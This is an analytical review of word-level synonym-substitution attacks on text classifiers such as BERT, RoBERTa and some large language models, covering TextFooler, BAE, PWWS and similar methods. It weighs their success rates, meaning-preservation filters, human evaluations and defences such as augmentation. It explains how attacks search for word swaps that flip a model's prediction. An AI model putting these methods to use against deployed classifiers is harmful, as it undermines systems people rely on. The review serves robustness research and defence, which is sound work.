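Swapping a word that expresses an opinion is riskier than swapping "film" for "movie", because the new word may express a different opinion. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) checked how often this happens in the IMDB attacks from the 2021 experiment in which people competed with automated methods. They looked up every swapped word in a standard list of words with sentiment value. The attacks targeted RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT.

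| Attack | Replaced words with sentiment value | New words with sentiment value |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| SememePSO | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| Genetic attack | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE | 16.5% | 4.3% |

Roughly four in five swaps replaced words with no sentiment of their own. But an IMDB review has room for many swaps. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in an average review, or about 13 words. If one in five of those expresses an opinion, a typical altered review has two or three opinion words replaced.

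The second column shows that the attacks often replace opinion words with words that aren't on the list. BAE must have done this for at least 74% of the opinion words it replaced, since only 4.3% of its new words had any sentiment value. Some of the new words may be rare synonyms missing from the list. Others are presumably neutral, in which case the swap weakens the verdict without reversing it, much as deleting "charming" did in the example.

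These shares probably understate how often attacks in general replace opinion words. Mozes and colleagues included only texts that a separate group of crowd workers judged to have kept their sentiment. Swaps of opinion words are the most likely to fail that test, so it would have removed many of them.

People were also more successful when they replaced words that mattered more to the classifier, measured as in TextFooler's first step. The correlation between the average importance of the replaced words and success was 0.26, which is modest but expected if RoBERTa depends on a few words.

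### Rare replacements

"Winsome" fooled the invented classifier because the word hardly ever appeared in its training data. Something similar happens in real attacks. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in BERT's Yelp training set, and checked whether each word was relatively more common in reviews with the correct label or the other label.

| Attack | Median occurrences: original → replacement | More common under the correct label: original → replacement |
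|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4,240 → 19 | 73% → 45% |
| PWWS | 5,715 → 13 | 75% → 34% |
| BAE | 4,601 → 44 | 76% → 42% |
| BERT-Attack | 4,521 → 3,398 | 75% → 36% |

A word that appears 19 times in hundreds of thousands of reviews gives the classifier little to learn from. If it replaces a familiar word of praise, the classifier loses much of its evidence for the positive label, even though the review means the same thing to a reader.

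Mozes and colleagues also found on IMDB that replacement words tend to be rarer than the originals, as when "galling" replaces "annoying". An earlier 2021 paper by Mozes and others had found the same pattern. In the later paper, the natural logarithms of the two words' frequencies differed by an average of 2.5 for TextFooler, so its replacements were typically about 12 times rarer than the originals. The factor was about 4.5 for the genetic attack and less than 2 for people.

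BERT-Attack's results are evidence that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Its replacements are nearly as common as the words they replace, yet it had the highest success rate of the four attacks on Yelp, at 93.5%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose constraints let it find more effective words, so it doesn't have to rely on ones BERT doesn't know. Judging by the last column of the table, some of these more effective words may have the opposite sentiment.

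If rare words caused the flips, successful attacks should use rarer words than failed ones. Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, and TextFooler's average was 2.5 in both groups. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself, so an attack that substitutes synonyms will introduce rare words whether or not they help flip the prediction.

### Training on unfamiliar words

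A better test is to make the words familiar and see whether the attack still works. Hauser and colleagues did this with data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training texts. In every training batch, they found the words that mattered most to BERT, up to 40% of the text, and replaced each with a random neighbour from the embedding TextFooler uses. They favoured less similar neighbours because attacks do too. Each altered copy kept its original's label. The training took about nine hours because they didn't have to run an attack.

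TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell from 90.5% to 29.8%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 97.3% to 97.1%. Hauser and colleagues also tried collecting 179,335 successful TextFooler attacks and training on those. This took 57 hours, and TextFooler then succeeded 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than before. They suspect that Yelp is so easy to attack that BERT learned little from the collected examples. On their other dataset, of news stories sorted by topic, the two methods worked about equally well.

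They then added a post-processing step. It makes eight copies of each text the classifier receives, swaps 40% of the words in each copy for random neighbours (again leaving function words alone), and adds up the logits from all eight. This cut TextFooler's success rate to 4.4%, with clean accuracy at 96.6%. Without the augmented training, post-processing cut the success rate to 6.1% but lowered clean accuracy to 94.5%.

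The 4.4% probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against the classifier without post-processing, then applied that step to the finished texts. An attacker facing the complete system could use its predictions to search for texts that still fool it after the random swaps. The researchers expect such attacks to remain difficult, but they didn't test any.

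Still, the results fit the idea that unfamiliar words cause many of the flips. Augmentation removed two-thirds of TextFooler's successes by training BERT on the kind of word TextFooler uses. In post-processing, further random swaps undid 85% of the remaining flips, which suggests that many of them were fragile. If "creepy" had made the review negative, replacing it with a neighbour such as "eerie" shouldn't make the review positive again.

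The training may have taught BERT that "winsome" is a word of praise, which would remove real flips. But Hauser and colleagues kept the old label on every altered copy, even though their own raters judged that most of the attacks' swaps don't preserve the meaning. BERT may therefore also have learned to disregard swapped words in general, including those that change the sentiment. That would remove artefacts and create missed errors in their place. Testing the augmented classifier on reviews with deliberately reversed sentiment would help to distinguish these effects, but Hauser and colleagues report no such test. The 61-point fall is good evidence that familiarity matters, but it doesn't show how many of the lost flips were real.

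### The number of tries

A classifier can handle nearly every harmless swap correctly and still have a high attack success rate, because the attack needs to find only one text that it gets wrong. TextFooler sent BERT an average of 166 queries for each MR sentence. About 20 of these went on deleting words, which leaves 146 for testing swaps. Suppose that each swap had a 1% chance of flipping the prediction, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flip would be

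1 − 0.99^146 = 77%

This is only an illustration, because real swaps aren't independent and a greedy search builds on its earlier choices. But it shows why a 77% success rate doesn't mean the classifier fails on 77% of reworded sentences.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect by varying the query limit while keeping the classifier the same. On MR, TextFooler flipped BERT's prediction 13.7% of the time with 50 queries per sentence, 51.9% with 100, and 73.2% with 150. On Yelp, the rate rose from 32.2% with 200 queries to 80.1% with 600.

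An attack can flip the prediction without this careful search if it changes more of the text. Hard-label attacks can't rank words by importance. The five that Guo and colleagues compared all start by replacing words with random synonyms until the prediction flips, then use their remaining queries to repair the text. On MR, this flipped BERT's prediction 90.7% of the time within 50 queries, but the four older attacks still had 22% to 31% of the words changed after all 50. Guo and colleagues' new method reduced this to 14%, compared with 11% for TextFooler on the few texts where it succeeded.

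Random synonyms can flip most predictions if enough words are replaced. Each replacement increases the chance that BERT will misclassify the review, but also the chance that the review's meaning has been damaged. A flip that required replacing a third of the words is therefore much weaker evidence of an error than one that required replacing a single word.

Mozes and colleagues report that people in the 2021 experiment needed about 11 queries per IMDB review, while SememePSO, an automated attack, needed about 140,000 for each success. People know what the words mean, so they can discard bad replacements without querying the classifier. An automated attack has to use more queries to make up for lacking that knowledge.

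### Large language models as classifiers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that synonym swaps still change many of the predictions made by large language models, although the results vary greatly with the method. This happens even though these models are trained on far more text than BERT and are therefore more likely to have learned words like "winsome".

Guo and colleagues make the most direct comparison with BERT on sentiment data. They sampled 500 texts each from MR and Yelp and attacked three language models, using the same small query budgets as before.

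| Classifier | MR, 50 queries per text | Yelp, 200 queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 97.1% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 89.6% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 96.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 50.7% |

The label "GPT-4o" is doubtful. The identifier in the paper, GPT-4o-mini-tts, is a text-to-speech model, so it isn't clear which model was tested. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and these rates may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

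On short sentences, two of the three language models did no better than BERT or only marginally better, but on the longer Yelp reviews all three did much better than BERT. A possible reason is that the writer's verdict appears in several places in a long review, unlike in a 20-word sentence, and the language models make better use of the parts the attack left unchanged.

The attacks also had to change more words to succeed. On Yelp, Guo and colleagues' new method changed 8% of the words to flip BERT and 22% to flip the model they call GPT-4o. The older attacks changed 31% to 35% to flip that same model. With that much of a review replaced, a good share of the flips could be artefacts or indeterminate. Guo and colleagues asked people to label some of their altered texts, but only those made to fool BERT, so nobody has checked the ones that fooled the language models.

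*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) brings back the soft-label attack by asking the language model how confident it is. The stated confidence is only approximate, but the attacker can use it to judge whether a swap has helped. In one SST-2 example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept answering "positive" through five different substitutions while the probability of the wrong label rose, and the answer eventually flipped with only two words changed. Success rates rose when the attack could change more words or choose from more synonyms for each, as they do with BERT.

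The single-query attack by Wang and colleagues prepares its texts on a stand-in classifier. It succeeded more than 40% of the time on several language models, including some of OpenAI's. This could be because large and small models share the same weaknesses. But label artefacts would also transfer, and probably better, because every good classifier should change its answer when a swap has made a positive review negative. Success on a second model therefore doesn't show that the first one made a mistake.

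The unguided edits that Sultana and colleagues tried on large models in other tasks almost never worked. Guo and colleagues report much higher success rates, but the two results needn't conflict, because Guo's attacks used the model's answers and kept changing words until the label flipped.

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a guided search with a check on whether the correct answer had changed. They tested Jev, a 2026 language model that returns decisions instead of text, on tasks such as customer support and content moderation. Language models reviewed the 822 texts with swapped synonyms and discarded 251, mostly because the correct answer might have changed. In the remaining texts, the swaps flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions.

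## Whether the swapped words keep the meaning

Attack designers use two kinds of filter to reject bad replacements before the classifier scores them. One limits which words may replace the original, and the other compares the sentence before and after the swap. Studies from 2020 to 2022 found that both filters remove many nonsensical replacements but still accept many that change the meaning, including some antonyms.

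### Synonyms from a dictionary

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet and applies no further check. WordNet groups synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the groups across senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a review that says "I highly recommend it". WordNet's only synonym for "recommend" in this sense is "commend". A second sense, to push for something, adds "urge" and "advocate", so PWWS may also produce "I highly urge it".

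Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in 4,140 news items to fool BERT. They used an automatic tool to identify the sense of each original word. In the main text, they report that 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for that sense, but in the appendix they give 16.2% for what appear to be the same swaps. By either count, about three-quarters were synonyms for a different sense of the word. In one item, PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos", and changed the "blood" that a scientist had analysed to "lineage". The tool must have misjudged some senses, but probably not enough to explain such a large share.

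### Word vectors and cosine similarity

TextFooler measures how close two words are in its embedding by their cosine similarity. For two words with vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

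An ordinary embedding is a poor source of synonyms. "Good" and "bad" both fit after "the food was", so their vectors are similar. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which are ordinary vectors adjusted to pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart. Hauser and colleagues explain that in such an embedding, perfect synonyms should have a cosine similarity of 1 and perfect antonyms a similarity of 0.

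Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.7, but three later studies of the attack all report 0.5. The genetic attack uses the same kind of vectors and limits the distance between them instead. When the vectors have length 1, as Morris and colleagues show, the two measures are interchangeable:

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The genetic attack's limit of 0.5 on the squared distance is therefore the same as a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

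Counter-fitting works well on dictionary antonyms. Chiang and Lee tested how well a cosine threshold separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The threshold scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. They found just 21 dictionary antonyms among about 132,000 swaps that TextFooler made in IMDB reviews.

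But replacing a word can reverse a sentence's meaning even when the two words aren't listed as antonyms. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on MR sentences. In one, "impossible" became "conceivable". In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT changed its prediction from positive to negative. A list of antonyms probably wouldn't pair "beautifully" with "terribly", but the swap turns a compliment into something close to an insult.

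### Words predicted by a language model

BERT-Attack and BAE take their candidates from a masked language model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *BERT-ATTACK* that their attack leaves the original word visible instead of hiding it. If the model were given only "I like the" followed by a blank, "dog" would fit as well as "cat". When the input includes "cat", the model should favour words closer in meaning to "cat".

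Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they remove antonyms with a dictionary. They still conclude that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated to the original word. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020), which reports success rates above 90%, also acknowledges that some of its candidates are not synonyms.

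Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and collected 30 candidate replacements for each from the counter-fitted vectors and from BERT, with the original word either hidden or visible. The table gives the average number of each kind of candidate among the 30.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Anything else |
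|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Leaving the word visible to BERT produced more synonyms, but they still made up fewer than one in 30 suggestions. Some suggestions in the last column are very strange. For "team", in a headline about a private space launch, the counter-fitted vectors produced "appliance" and "chore", and BERT with the word hidden produced "helicopter" and "planet".

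These are only candidates, and an attack might still reject the bad ones. TextFooler didn't reject enough of them. On SST-2, 0.9% of the replacements it used were synonyms in the right sense, 3.3% were synonyms in the wrong sense, and about 90% fell into the "anything else" group. Some words in that group may be acceptable, since WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge them.

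### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder turns a text into a single vector, so an attack can compare two texts by cosine similarity, just as it compares two words. TextFooler and BAE both use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and apply it only to the swapped word and the seven words on either side. TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.878, and BAE requires at least 0.936.

The weakness of this check is that most of the text stays the same. Suppose an encoder simply averaged the vectors of n words, and that all these vectors had the same length and were at right angles to one another. Replacing k of the words with completely unrelated ones would give a similarity of

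(n − k) / n

If similarity were just the share of words left unchanged, one swap in a 15-word window would score 14/15, or 0.933, which is enough to pass TextFooler's similarity check. One swap in a 200-word review would score 0.995. Real encoders are more sophisticated, but they have the same weakness, in that one swap lowers the score less in a longer text, even if it changes the meaning.

Chiang and Lee tested encoders' similarity scores by replacing between one and ten words in news items with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms, and even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher. A larger and newer encoder did no better, but two encoders trained on human ratings of similarity separated antonyms from synonyms more clearly. All of these encoders date from 2022 or earlier. A current language model that reads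 both texts, like the reviewers in the 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, may be a better filter.

TextFooler also weakens the check by comparing each new version with the previous version instead of the original. Hauser and colleagues found this, and the algorithm that Jin and colleagues published confirms it. In the simple averaging model, five unrelated swaps in one window would each score 0.933 and pass, but the final text would have a similarity of only 10/15, or 0.67, to the original. When Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare every version with the original, its success rate on Yelp fell from 90.5% to 49.2%.

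TextFooler's semantic similarity check, as originally used, rejected few successful attacks. Based on Jin and colleagues' accuracy figures, removing it would have raised the success rate from 86.6% to 92.8% on MR and from 85.0% to 87.7% on IMDB. The check did improve some replacements. For example, "expressive" faces became "affective" with the check and "diction" without it.

### Asking people about the meaning

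Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful attacks for every combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues proposed that an acceptable text should average at least 4 ("agree").

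TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 3.28 across three datasets, close to "not sure". On IMDB, TextFooler averaged 3.41, while the genetic attack's texts, made to fool an LSTM, averaged 2.70. The genetic attack did worse even though it requires more similar words, possibly because it has no sentence check, as Morris and colleagues suggest. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a text.

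Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that people would accept. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 texts at each level. They chose 0.98 as the sentence threshold because workers agreed on average that texts at that level kept their meaning. This threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 because they measured similarity with a different encoder, a version of BERT trained for that task.

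Their stricter version of TextFooler combines these two thresholds with an automatic grammar checker. The last three columns of the table show its success rate on BERT with one of the three checks removed.

| Dataset | Meaning rating: TextFooler → stricter attack | Success rate: TextFooler → stricter attack | No word check | No sentence check | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
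| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

The word check accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeds more often on IMDB than TextFooler did, even with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. The sentence check stops more attacks on MR's short sentences, where a single swap changes a larger part of the text. The grammar check barely changes the success rate.

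The table gives average ratings, so some of the stricter attack's texts must still have scored below 4, and on Yelp even the average was slightly below that. But the ratings rose on all three datasets, while the success rate fell by at least 71 points.

### The attack authors' own evaluations

The attacks' designers reported much better results. Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers with a university-level education to compare 100 MR sentences with versions that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM. The average similarity score was 0.91, with "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The judges also gave 92% of the altered sentences the same sentiment as the originals.

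Li and colleagues had three people rate original IMDB reviews and versions altered by BERT-Attack for meaning and grammar. The altered reviews scored 3.9 out of 5 for meaning, and the originals scored 4.1. Since the originals also have a score, the judges apparently rated each review on its own. If so, the scores show that the altered reviews still made sense but don't show whether they kept their original meaning.

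The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap between the 0.91 and the "not sure" that Morris and colleagues found for the same attack. They point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs, as in "The food was good" and "The food was bad". The two studies also attacked different classifiers, and Jin and colleagues' judges had to pass a test before they began, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

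Crowd workers can also accept swaps that change the meaning. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added an explanation and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

### The argument that BERT is robust

Hauser and colleagues argue that almost none of these attacks are valid, and conclude that BERT is much more robust than the success rates suggest. They asked workers about individual swaps, first as pairs of words and then in short fragments of the text. Each test used 100 swaps per attack. Workers answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and a swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

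The argument has three premises:

1. People accept only a small share of the swaps. For TextFooler, the share in context is 24%.
2. An attack is valid only if every one of its swaps is valid.
3. The swaps are independent, so the chance that all of them are valid is the product of the separate chances.

If q is the share of valid swaps, an attack with n swaps is then valid with a probability of q^n. For TextFooler this is 24% with one swap, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Hauser and colleagues average over the number of swaps that attacks actually make. If p(n) is the share of successful attacks with n swaps, then

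share of valid attacks = p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

| Attack | Valid swaps, words alone | Valid swaps, in context | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 21% | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 0% | 3% | about 1% |

PWWS does worse in context, as expected, because it often picks the wrong sense of a word. BAE has the strictest sentence check of the four attacks, but its swaps are the least acceptable, which is further evidence that such a check can't guarantee that a swap keeps the meaning.

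The first premise is plausible, but 24% is a rough figure. With 100 swaps, the margin of error runs from about 17% to 33%, so the result for three swaps could be from 0.5% to 3.6%. The swaps come from both Yelp reviews and news items, and Hauser and colleagues don't say in what proportion. Even so, their judges were more lenient than Chiang and Lee's WordNet count for news items, in which only 9% of TextFooler's swaps were synonyms in any sense or other forms of the original word. If people accept 24%, they must accept quite a few of the replacements that Chiang and Lee put in the "anything else" group.

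### The cut-off and the fragments

The result also depends on the cut-off of 5. Five judges rated each swap in context. If four somewhat agreed and one was neutral, the average would be 4.8, and the swap would count as invalid even though nobody objected to it. With a cut-off of 6 ("agree"), 12% of TextFooler's swaps count as valid. The estimate is low at any cut-off from 5 to 6, but a more lenient cut-off would raise it.

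The judges saw fragments of about 11 words with the changed word highlighted. Hauser and colleagues justify this by arguing that people who compare two long documents won't bother with the details. That is a fair criticism of earlier evaluations, but a fragment can also leave out context that would make the change harmless. If a review has already said that the acting was dreadful, an odd replacement for "weak" in a later sentence may do little harm. Morris and colleagues partly avoided both problems by showing whole passages with the changes highlighted, and their workers were unsure about TextFooler's texts rather than rejecting nearly all of them.

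### Whether swaps are independent

Hauser and colleagues admit that swaps aren't independent, but argue that this makes them overestimate the chance that all the swaps are valid, partly because the last swap tends to be milder. If the chance of being valid is 40% for the last of three swaps and 16% for each of the other two, the average is still 24%, but the chance that all three are valid falls from 1.4% to 1.0%. They also expect people to be less tolerant of several changes in one sentence than of each change alone.

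But differences between texts push the estimate the other way. Some texts are easier to reword than others. Suppose that 60% of swaps are valid in a quarter of the texts and 12% are valid in the rest. The average is again 24%, but for attacks with three swaps the share of valid attacks becomes

0.25 × 0.60³ + 0.75 × 0.12³ = 5.5%

This is four times the estimate that assumes independence. The estimate may also be too low for attacks that need only one swap. TextFooler chooses its last swap for similarity, and in these attacks the only swap is the last one, so it is probably valid more than 24% of the time. These attacks contribute much of the estimated 4%, so the true figure for TextFooler could be higher or lower. It would probably remain small under the same definition of validity, but confirming this would require ratings of complete altered texts.

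### From changed meaning to changed label

The most serious problem with Hauser and colleagues' argument is that a text can lose much of its meaning and still express the same sentiment. They require every swap to preserve the meaning, as the attack papers claim their swaps do, and by that standard the criticism is largely justified.

A flip can be real even when a swapped word is not a synonym, as in one of the ten random attacks that Morris and colleagues print. In the original sentence, a film has "some clever bits" but is "only partly satisfying", and BERT labelled the sentence negative. TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", and BERT then labelled it positive with 50.4% confidence. "Smithereens" is not an acceptable synonym here, but the verdict on the film is the same, so the flip is real if readers took the original as negative.

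News items show the same difference. Chiang and Lee reproduce one in which TextFooler changed arthritis patients in Singapore to bursitis patients in Malaysia. The facts are now wrong, but the story is still about patients and their drugs.

In their error analysis, Jin and colleagues accept that TextFooler sometimes picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when it replaces "shows" with "testify", but they note that such a change may not affect the overall sentiment. In natural language inference, by contrast, changing "kid" to "girl" can mean that a conclusion no longer follows.

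The result depends heavily on whether swaps must preserve the meaning or only the sentiment. With a 24% chance of preserving the meaning at each swap, the chance that three swaps all do so is 1.4%, but it rises to 73% if each swap has a 90% chance of leaving the sentiment unchanged. The 90% is invented but plausible, because roughly four in five swaps in the IMDB attacks that Mozes and colleagues studied replaced words with no sentiment value. Requiring every swap to be valid is also too strict for sentiment, because garbling one compliment in a long review may not change the overall sentiment.

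Morris and colleagues observe that preserving a text's meaning normally preserves the correct answer, except in unusual tasks such as telling modern English from Shakespeare's. The share of attacks that preserve meaning is therefore a rough minimum for the share that preserve the correct sentiment label. It is only rough because judges may accept a near-synonym with a different tone, such as "simplistic" for "simple". If the 4% estimate is right, at least about 4% of TextFooler's flips are real. The rest could be real flips, artefacts or indeterminate, so the estimate doesn't establish that BERT was right about them.

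### What strict thresholds leave out

Attacking with only acceptable swaps is a better test of robustness than counting how many of TextFooler's flips are invalid. TextFooler stops at the first flip it finds, so an invalid flip doesn't rule out a valid one for the same text. The stricter attack by Morris and colleagues allows only acceptable swaps, and it still flipped BERT's predictions on 5% to 14% of the reviews and sentences BERT had classified correctly.

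These rates are probably too low. Hauser and colleagues argue that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also discard swaps that people consider valid. In their data, the chance that judges accept a swap rises steadily with both word and sentence similarity, but some acceptable swaps have low scores. Any fixed threshold will therefore accept some bad swaps or reject some good ones.

They tried several intermediate settings on Yelp, comparing each altered text with the original. The table shows how much the success rate depends on the setting.

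| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success rate on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 11.1% |

Hauser and colleagues report no human ratings of the texts these versions produced, so it isn't clear which setting comes closest to BERT's real error rate.

High thresholds also favour swapping a word for another form of itself, such as "films" for "film". Chiang and Lee found that these forms usually have a higher cosine similarity than true synonyms do. In the stricter attack on news items, such swaps made up 43% of the total, compared with 5% for TextFooler. Many are ungrammatical, but the grammar checker misses most of them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported only 0.97 errors.

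Such swaps rarely change the sentiment, so the flips they cause are probably real. But they mostly test whether BERT can handle bad grammar rather than synonyms. An example from Li and colleagues is closer to what the attacks are meant to find. In a negative IMDB review of a television adaptation of *Northanger Abbey*, BERT-Attack replaced "story" with "plot", and the prediction became positive. The printed extract contains no other change, and it still describes the viewer's urge to throw things at the screen.

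## Whether the altered text keeps its sentiment label

An attack can garble the details of a review without changing its overall sentiment, so the most direct way to check a flip is to ask people what sentiment the altered text expresses. Several research groups have done this, with very different results. For IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, one group found that 41% kept their original label and another found 93%.

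### The same attack at 41% and 93%

The 41% comes from Asthana and colleagues, who randomly sampled 30 successful attacks for each combination of attack, classifier and dataset, or 15 for IMDB because its reviews are long. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one altered text at a time. Each of the 5,581 texts, including the abuse data, received five ratings on a five-point scale, and a neutral median counted as a lost label. Across all the attacks, 52.4% of the IMDB reviews and 50.7% of the SST-2 sentences kept their label. For TextFooler, the rates were 41% on IMDB and 43% on SST-2.

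The 93% comes from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, the 2021 experiment in which people competed with automated attacks. The researchers attacked RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews and recruited raters through Prolific, a similar marketplace. The raters also used a five-point scale, but the researchers averaged each text's ratings (about 3.5 ratings per text) and excluded 80 texts that averaged exactly 3.

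Differences in how neutral ratings were treated explain only part of the gap. If a share u of Asthana and colleagues' TextFooler reviews had a neutral median, leaving those out would raise the 41% to 0.41/(1 − u). To reach 93%, u would have to be 56%, which is hard to believe because IMDB is a collection of strongly positive and strongly negative reviews. The 80 texts that the 2021 researchers left out were at most 9% of the altered ones. If TextFooler had its proportional share of them, counting them as failures would lower its 93% only to about 85%.

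Chance can't explain the whole gap either. The 41% comes from only about 45 reviews, but the margin of error still puts it between about 28% and 56%. The choice of classifier probably made little difference, because Asthana and colleagues' overall rates were 65% to 69% across the three models they attacked. The raters are therefore the most likely explanation.

### What careless raters would produce

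Suppose the workers had clicked at random on the five-point scale. A positive text would keep its label if at least three of its five ratings were 4 or 5. Each rating has a 40% chance of being one of these, so the probability is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 31.7%

The same calculation applies to negative texts and ratings of 1 or 2. Among the individual attacks, BAE's rate on SST-2 (31%) and VIPER's rate on IMDB (35%) are close to this figure. VIPER replaces letters with similar-looking characters.

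Careless workers don't have to click uniformly, though. They might lean towards one end of the scale. Let a be the chance that their median is above 3 and b the chance that it is below 3, whatever the text says. In a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the share of preserved labels is then

(a + b) / 2

This can't exceed 50%, because a and b add up to at most 1. The rates of 50.7% and 52.4% are barely higher. Attentive workers would also produce such rates if the attacks had changed the sentiment of half the texts, so we can't tell from the figures alone whether anyone was careless.

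The limit is different for the abuse data, where about 81% of the texts kept their label on each of the three datasets. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments there, so a worker who labelled everything toxic would have matched every original label. This could explain some of the 30-point difference between abuse and sentiment. Another reason is that abuse is hard to remove by accident. In one Wikipedia comment, TextFooler replaced "moron" with its synonym "cretin", and the rest of the comment was just as insulting as before.

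The misspelling attacks in the sample are a useful check on the raters, because DeepWordBug only changes letters, which rarely turns criticism into praise. Yet only 58% of its SST-2 sentences kept their label, compared with 80% of its IMDB reviews. The other 42% must include some sentences that were already lukewarm, some that the misspellings made hard to read, and some that workers rated carelessly. Ratings of the unaltered sentences by the same workers would have shown how much each of these mattered, but Asthana and colleagues report none.

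Including misspellings also raises the average for SST-2. Label survival on SST-2 averages 47% for the six attacks that replace whole words with other words and 57% for the other six. On IMDB the averages are 49% and 52%. The study therefore suggests that slightly under half of the labels survive word substitution, though this estimate is probably too low given the neutral medians and the doubts about the raters.

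### Comparing altered texts with unaltered ones

Even careful readers sometimes disagree with a dataset's label on an unaltered text. Researchers who evaluate only altered texts attribute all such disagreement to the attack.

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, avoided the problem. Their attack uses the classifier's weights to estimate the nearest point at which the prediction would change, then picks the WordNet synonym that moves the text furthest in that direction. On IMDB, it flipped 96% to 99% of the predictions of two older kinds of neural network while replacing about 3% of the words, or roughly eight words in an average review.

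Five Mechanical Turk workers then labelled each of 100 altered reviews and the 100 originals, shuffled together. The majority label matched the dataset on 92% of the originals and 90% of the altered reviews. In one example, the attack replaced "tedious" with "wordy", which changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The reviewer was still glad to have missed the film at the cinema, so the sentiment is still negative and the flip is real.

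With only 100 reviews in each group, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points. The result is therefore consistent with a twentieth of the altered reviews having changed sentiment, but not a fifth. On news stories, where the attack had to replace about 15% of the words, the workers' accuracy fell further, from 90% to 81%.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger comparison with 378 participants. The altered texts came from nine attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the IMDB, MR and Yelp datasets. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, and never saw two versions of the same text. Participants could answer only "positive" or "negative". They chose the dataset's label for 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones.

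Participants put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original, as stated in the paper's introduction. They also rejected the dataset's label for 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only the difference, about 17 points.

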